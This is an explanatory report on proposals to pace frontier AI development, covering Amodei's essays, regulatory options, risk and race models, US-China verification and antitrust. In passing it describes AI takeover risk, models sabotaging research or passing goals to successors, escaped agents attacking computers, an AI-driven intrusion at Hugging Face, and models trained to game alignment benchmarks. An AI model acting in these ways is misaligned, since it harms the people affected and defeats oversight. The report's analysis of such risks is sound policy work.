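Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on September 12. Besides the speed-up in AI research, Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as a reason for changing his mind, and he urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), limits on the rate of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree with government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman and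 Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He now answers that developers would use it to align and safeguard their models, outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, and the public would get a say in how people use the technology.

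On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use, and releases if it followed a defined procedure. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that a company that complied should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

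Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Five ways to set the pace

The principles don't specify what a regulator would limit. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, spent about a week working out four options for US companies, which it describes in *How to pace the US frontier*. Amodei's waiting period is a fifth option.

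| Rule | Example | What it limits | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on capability research | All computing power serves customers | Any improvement in frontier models | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | What remains for capability research | What the chips are doing, and that the company publishes its safety work |
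| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | How much AI speeds up the building of its successors | Which models staff use, and whether each task counts as AI research |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1% per company | The danger itself | Enough of the company's plans and systems to estimate the risk ahead |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days after training | How soon a new model can help build the next | When training ended, how capable the model is, and what staff use it for |

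A pause is the easiest rule to start and to check, so the AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap. But a company could generate training data in advance and use it when the pause ends, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A pause would also leave no chips for safety research if every chip had to serve customers.

Minimum shares avoid that problem, but they would force a drastic change. In the example, only 5% of computing power would remain for capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier developer, which spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. That left at most 27% for customers, a share such a company would have to increase more than 2.5-fold to reach the 70% minimum.

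Companies could also cheat by disguising research as customer service. An outside firm might buy access to a company's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would rely on inspectors and protected whistleblowers to catch violations.

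Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also improves a model's abilities. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety allocation for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with a 5% minimum, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising it once the publication rules work.

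If a company's researchers had to wait nine months before using a new model, the company could still train models as large as it liked. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest one can. The lag also makes it harder for a new model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Customers would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give society more warning of what was coming. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have little reason to object, since they should expect the lag to slow research only slightly.

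But inspectors would have to decide what counts as AI research in companies where AI already writes much of the code. Amodei's waiting period, which a regulator could lengthen, has the same difficulty. He points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips work more efficiently, and he wants to draw a line between that and a model that builds its successor without human involvement. His rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would also have to judge how big an improvement is.

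The risk cap directly limits the danger people fear, an irreversible AI takeover. Several outside assessors would estimate how likely a company's operations were to cause one in the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. Unlike the other rules, the cap would reward safer development, because a company could continue at full speed if it had a good safety case, or adopt a safer but less efficient design to stay below the cap.

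The 1% example comes from a judgement that careful regulation could reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. This is an enormous risk to permit. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If slower progress stretched the 18 months to 30 and all three companies stayed at the cap, the total risk would be about 60%.

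Nobody can yet measure such a risk this precisely, and companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of computing power. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run risk cap would be the best of its four options. By December, Lifland, writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland disagreed with Amodei, who would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

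### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A regulator might want to promise the public both that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that the country won't fall behind a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep both promises. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The deadline allows each level of ability to arrive up to 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the whole period can last up to 30 months.

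The hazard is the monthly rate at which humans would irreversibly lose control of AI if they had not lost it already. Gan writes it as

λ = [h + k × v] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, which builds up for as long as people use it. k is the danger of advancing to a more capable model, per unit of progress, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69.

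The conflict between the two promises then follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so people would lose control after about 11 days on average. The ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0492, about 57 times lower.
2. Dividing a number by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. All of them would take 17.2 months, allowing for rounding.
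4. The deadline allows 30 months, so safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times, as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because a company that devoted everything to safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore proposes "learn-then-replay", in which all computing power goes to safety research for the first year. The company then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match its original pace with an eighth of the total instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

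The plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the value of the first two years of service but only 13% of the value over five years, because AI services are worth far more in the later years.

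Better evidence about safety research would make the promises cheaper to keep, as these versions of the plan show:

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Risk at the assumed productivity | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share the spare computing power with customers | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
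| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9%, but the ceiling fails | 4.7% | 51% |

Customers lose less than a third as much over five years as under the most cautious plan if the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level. But if productivity might be only half that level, the regulator cannot make both promises.

### How much of this is measurement?

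Very little of the scenario rests on measurement. Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements: the 18-month period, the 75% risk at full speed, the 40% risk under careful regulation, the three companies and the year of delay available to the United States. Gan also chooses how the danger grows with capability, how it divides between operating a model and advancing to a new one, and how quickly extra computing power produces safety knowledge. The assumption that computing power doubles every six months has more support, because the amount used to train models has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s.

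The productivity of safety research matters most, and Gan inferred it from two assumptions. If careful regulation reduces the risk from 75% to 40%, and if it has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, then safety research at its usual level must remove 8.3% of the remaining danger each month. Amodei believes that current models have made safety research far more productive, but Gan notes that this belief doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

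A rate of 8.3% a month is about 64% a year. In Bostrom's scenario for a late pause, safety research progresses slightly faster than this for about four months and then slows sharply. Thirty months of research would provide only about 3.2 of the 5.8 halvings if his rates describe the usual effort and if, as in Gan's model, putting all computing power into safety makes learning 2.74 times as fast. Under Bostrom's assumptions, then, the regulator would have to give up one of the promises.

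The 75% risk is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower risk would not change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but it would greatly change how worthwhile it was to give up a year of AI services.

### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could make things worse, because each step would be just as dangerous and people would operate dangerous models for longer. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when models are most dangerous.

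This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the slowdown to come late. Like Bostrom, it thinks time is worth more once very capable AI can help with the research, and it criticises fixed shares of computing power for adding most of the delay too early. In Gan's basic scenario, by contrast, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the very start, where it reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn early protects all later models.

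The disagreement depends on how well lessons from weaker models carry over. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, but half of the early knowledge is useless by then, the best time to start the pause moves to a little after nine months. Waiting until then reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately, so even assumptions that favour a late pause give it only a small advantage. A long wait also leaves less room for error, since three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months.

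Some of the benefit of slowing down can be had without slowing capability research. In Gan's paper on allocating computing power, a company shifts computing power from serving customers to safety work and keeps its capability research at the usual pace. If it makes most of this shift early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the risk without the shift were 25%, it would fall to 14%. A company could do this alone without falling behind in capability, though it would lose revenue.

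### Six weeks and fourteen days

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily or be suspected of seeking regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect their own position. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, and Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning. But a company that asks for rules while continuing at full speed may still be sincere if it believes that slowing down without the others would achieve little.

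Anthropic has since taken some steps on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. More than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

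Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 9% in 14 days and by roughly 46 to 77% in 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times saw the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and says the company may extend it.

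Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay the most powerful systems. The figures are medians of very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

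The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the same forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the same six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may give up a large part of its lead, but its researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so most of the progress still arrives on time. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost than that it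 has slowed frontier AI development. The 100 employees may matter more than the delay, because they can make the time more productive.

Other critics think the whole approach slows development too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period. He imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, with waiting periods that would add up to 12 weeks.

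Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks even the best practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate", so a race to copy them would not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He does support Amodei's positions on state laws and liability.

Lifland supports the waiting period and most of Amodei's other principles, but expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately. Lifland now says the group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

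Amodei's promise to wait longer if necessary will test Sacks's suspicion better than the first delay. If the safety work is unfinished in January and rivals are already training their next models, Anthropic could lose much more than six weeks of its lead by delaying again.

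## Why hold back if rivals do not?

A careful developer that slows down alone may only let a careless one build transformative AI first. The technology would still arrive, perhaps a few months late, but its builders would take fewer precautions. The careful developer would also lose its influence over customers, regulators and the rest of the industry. If this is right, slowing down alone makes the world less safe.

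The argument applies to countries too. Anthropic has warned that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and could use the best models to automate repression. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

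Investors add to the pressure. Martin observed in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, another rival, pushed back against the idea of a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

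### When restraint is stable

People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI fits that description depends on the payoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with two countries. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally if they make the same choice. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and holding back lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both hold back, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

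The third column of the table shows Gan's payoffs. The last two columns change only the risks.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | 20% risk if one races, 40% if both | 35% if one races, 40% if both | 35% if one races, 60% if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Race | Hold back | 3.2 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Hold back | Race | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Race | Race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

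With Gan's figures, racing is always the better choice, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they could have had. If a lone racer runs a 35% risk, neither country gains by abandoning a joint pause, so the pause is stable as long as each trusts the other. A race is stable too, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back. If the risk also rises to 60% when both race, a country should hold back even if its rival does not.

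Someone who says "they will race anyway" is therefore also claiming something about how dangerous racing is, or at least how dangerous the rival thinks it is.

### Why races cut corners

Developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

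Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

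or at complete safety if this is more than 1. As more teams join, cutting a corner still brings the same advantage, but each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster. Every team therefore becomes less careful.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1. With these values, the highest possible capability gives a team twice the advantage it could get by dropping all its precautions.

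| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between five fully informed teams lowers the risk from 67% to 45%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team with no need to gamble.

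### When rivals can respond

In that model, each team decides only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the danger is low and pace themselves without government help if it is high. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

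The danger may have to be very high before firms prefer pacing. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 30% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast. Keeping to the safe pace would reduce their growth by 15 percentage points. They would be better off pacing together only if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 15% a year. The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

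They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safer, but the teams in their model could respond to information only by cutting corners. Firms that can slow down and speed up again can also use information to check that a rival is keeping to the safe pace. The later model is closer to the present situation, so it supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased AI models.

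*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the 2013 model, more firms make the race faster and more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives spend billions on building a technology they warn about.

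One reply to the opening objection follows from the same model. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, because they were hurrying partly to keep up with it. But such a commitment is hard to make convincing, and rivals have little reason to slow down if the company can quietly speed up again. The economists also warn against simply restricting computing power. When there are few competitors, additional resources can make them safer, because they can devote more to safety as well as speed.

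Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that favour cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A developer is more likely to cooperate if it:

- trusts the others to do the same;
- gains more when everyone cooperates;
- loses less if it turns out to be the only one cooperating;
- gains less by exploiting the others' restraint;
- expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

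Sharing the benefits of AI would help with several of these. If the winner in Gan's example had to give the loser a quarter of the value of control, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 2.4 instead of 3.2, and holding back against a racer would be worth 1.4 instead of 0.6. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But the winner would have to keep its promise, and by then perhaps nobody could force it to.

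### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues think states might agree to stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its system. A state that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be far greater than 1.

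The table shows how large C must be before a state would rather pause, calculated from their formulas.

| State | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with the outcome twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, but the loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning an even race | Any | 1.4 |
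| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states race if they put C, the harm of human extinction relative to the benefit of winning, below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they can sustain a joint pause if they trust each other, and above 8.9 each would pause alone. A government that takes extinction seriously might well consider it nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments act on how bad they believe extinction would be, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they think it is growing as experts, voters and governments become more worried.

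A clear lead makes restraint easier for the leader but harder for the follower, whose best hope is to overtake while the leader is being careful. So if the United States is the leader, its willingness to pause would not show that China was willing too.

The model makes some convenient assumptions. A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" means something closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. Neither side can cheat, and both agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban, co-wrote the paper. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, though not to reject the mathematics.

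### How long could the United States hold back?

Most estimates put American models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated in November that it was six to nine months. The same month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). By contrast, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) described a Stanford report that found the gap had almost closed.

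A leader can stop for longer than its lead before the follower catches up if the follower has been learning from it, because the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

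Gan gives a formula for this. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, then

time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and a six-month lead allows a halt of 12 months.

| Lead | Longest halt if the follower copies nothing | If half its progress is copied | If 80% is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
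| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |

Nobody has measured the copied share directly. A halt this long would also use up the whole lead, but the leader could hold back for longer by slowing down instead. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. A leader that stayed above that pace would not fall behind, though its lead would shrink.

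Even a halt by one side could greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. In this scenario, which starts from very pessimistic assumptions, that risk is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month halt by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month halt by both countries lowers it to 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that the halt can last longer, and a 24-month halt lowers the risk to 7%.

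These results assume that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the follower completes its less careful programme anyway, the risk is 79% even after a 24-month joint halt. The objection to holding back alone is therefore strongest if a safe leader could not protect anyone from a careless follower.

If a follower is racing, a monthly risk cap or a lag on research models would make the leader's work safer but raise the total risk, because these rules slow the leader most near the end. The follower could then catch up when both have very dangerous systems.

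Better security would give the leader more time. If the follower copied half as fast, it would take almost 15 months to catch up instead of 12, while slowing its own research by a quarter would raise the 12 months to 13.5. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead might just hand the results to China.

The United States also has more computing power than China, roughly seven times as much by Wang's estimate. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that the ordinary safety rules advocates were asking for in late 2025 would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in the race. That estimate does not cover a pause.

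### Checking chips and data centres

According to the AI Futures Project, the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades. Under an agreement, each side would need to know that the other was complying. Frontier AI is easier to inspect than most software because it depends on enormous numbers of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were used only as their owners said, and find any undeclared ones.

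The first task looks manageable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, fitted outside the chips, that checks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre that is supposed to be serving customers. If the training run is long, the meter catches most cheating within a day. The best evasion the researchers found is still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needs 93% more computing power for the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world for evidence of how the owner uses the chips.

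Inspection could also expose secrets, which might stop governments from agreeing to it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could avoid this. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a separate facility that both sides have checked. Computers in that facility could test for compliance without revealing the underlying data. With serious effort, such a system might be ready within a few years.

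Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. The network-monitoring proposal does not cover them, and neither does *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for agreements between rival states. Its author thinks the solutions are more political than technical. An agreement would probably need to track chips from the factory onwards, but some have already been sold.

Verification also becomes harder with time. In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their models but continue to install chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. The leader would then have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

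With the payoffs in Gan's original example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. But as the available time shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to maintain that 32%, and eventually they cost more than the countries gain from the agreement.

| Conditions | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
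|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of each change is more informative than the month. Deterrence at this level is also fragile, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Because the problem comes from the growing stock of chips, an agreement that limited new chips would last longer.

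This matters for the AI Futures Project's plan, which includes a five-year pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The group recognises that chips left unused during an agreement could power a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power.

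### What governments have agreed

Diplomacy is nowhere near producing such a system. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported that expectations of a serious accord were low and mutual suspicion was deep. The two governments did agree that month on a hotline for AI incidents. It could help if escaped agents from one country attacked computers in the other, whose government might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. But the hotline does not limit what either side builds or let either check the other's data centres.

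Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since 2019, and have published reports on the meaning of key terms. This work is slow, but inspectors could not enforce a limit on "training" if the two sides defined the word differently.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Independent checks might eventually lead to inspections, but the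 proposal so far contains no limit on the speed of AI development.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American companies also face antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Car makers who agreed to delay better models would probably be breaking the law, and a pact to delay better AI looks similar. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and struck down the ban.

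Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one, and ABC News reported that OpenAI supported working with other frontier companies with or without government help. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

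The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed on something. Several executives can publicly say that the industry should slow down without making a deal, and Anthropic could delay its own training run without asking anyone. Altman is probably right about much safety work, since companies can share a newly discovered flaw or a test method without restricting what they sell. But pacing requires companies to coordinate when they train their next models, and an agreement on that would be much riskier.

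Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could also protect agreements that had little to do with safety, such as agreements to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations were legally safe, but it would not bind a court hearing a private lawsuit. The race models suggest that having fewer competitors would often be safer, but antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from reducing competition.

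Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the pace itself. Companies that obey a legal limit on the speed of AI development do not need to make a deal with one another, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a limit.

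## Who checks the developers, and have they kept their promises?

Speed limits on AI development, safety frameworks and promises to test models before release work only if someone outside the companies can tell whether the companies are keeping to them. For most of the industry's history, outsiders have known only what developers chose to tell them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let evaluators work inside the company, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. The evaluators learned far more than they could have from a published report, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before anyone else could read it.

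### What each kind of check can discover

| Check | What it can reveal | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | What the company knows and is willing to disclose | The company | Nobody assesses it | The company |
| One-off test before release | What a finished model can do | The company, a government or the tester's donors | Usually the company | Depends on the agreement |
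| Audit | Whether the company does what a standard or its own policy requires | Usually the company | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| Embedded evaluation | How the company trains models, uses them internally and makes decisions | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | The evaluator, after redactions |
| Incident report | What has already gone wrong, if the company noticed | The company | Nobody assesses it at first | The company or the regulator |
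| Whistleblowing | What managers would rather hide | The employee, if it costs them their job | Nobody | The employee, within the law |

A one-off test comes too late to show how a company used a model before releasing it, and some models, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, are never released.

An audit can cover internal models too, but auditors need a standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on them. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had run every test it promised without learning whether the model was safe.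 Cotra works for METR, so this warning comes from within the profession that would do the auditing.

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, disclosed it three days before OpenAI's own monitoring flagged it, so a reporting rule that covered only developers would have produced a later report.

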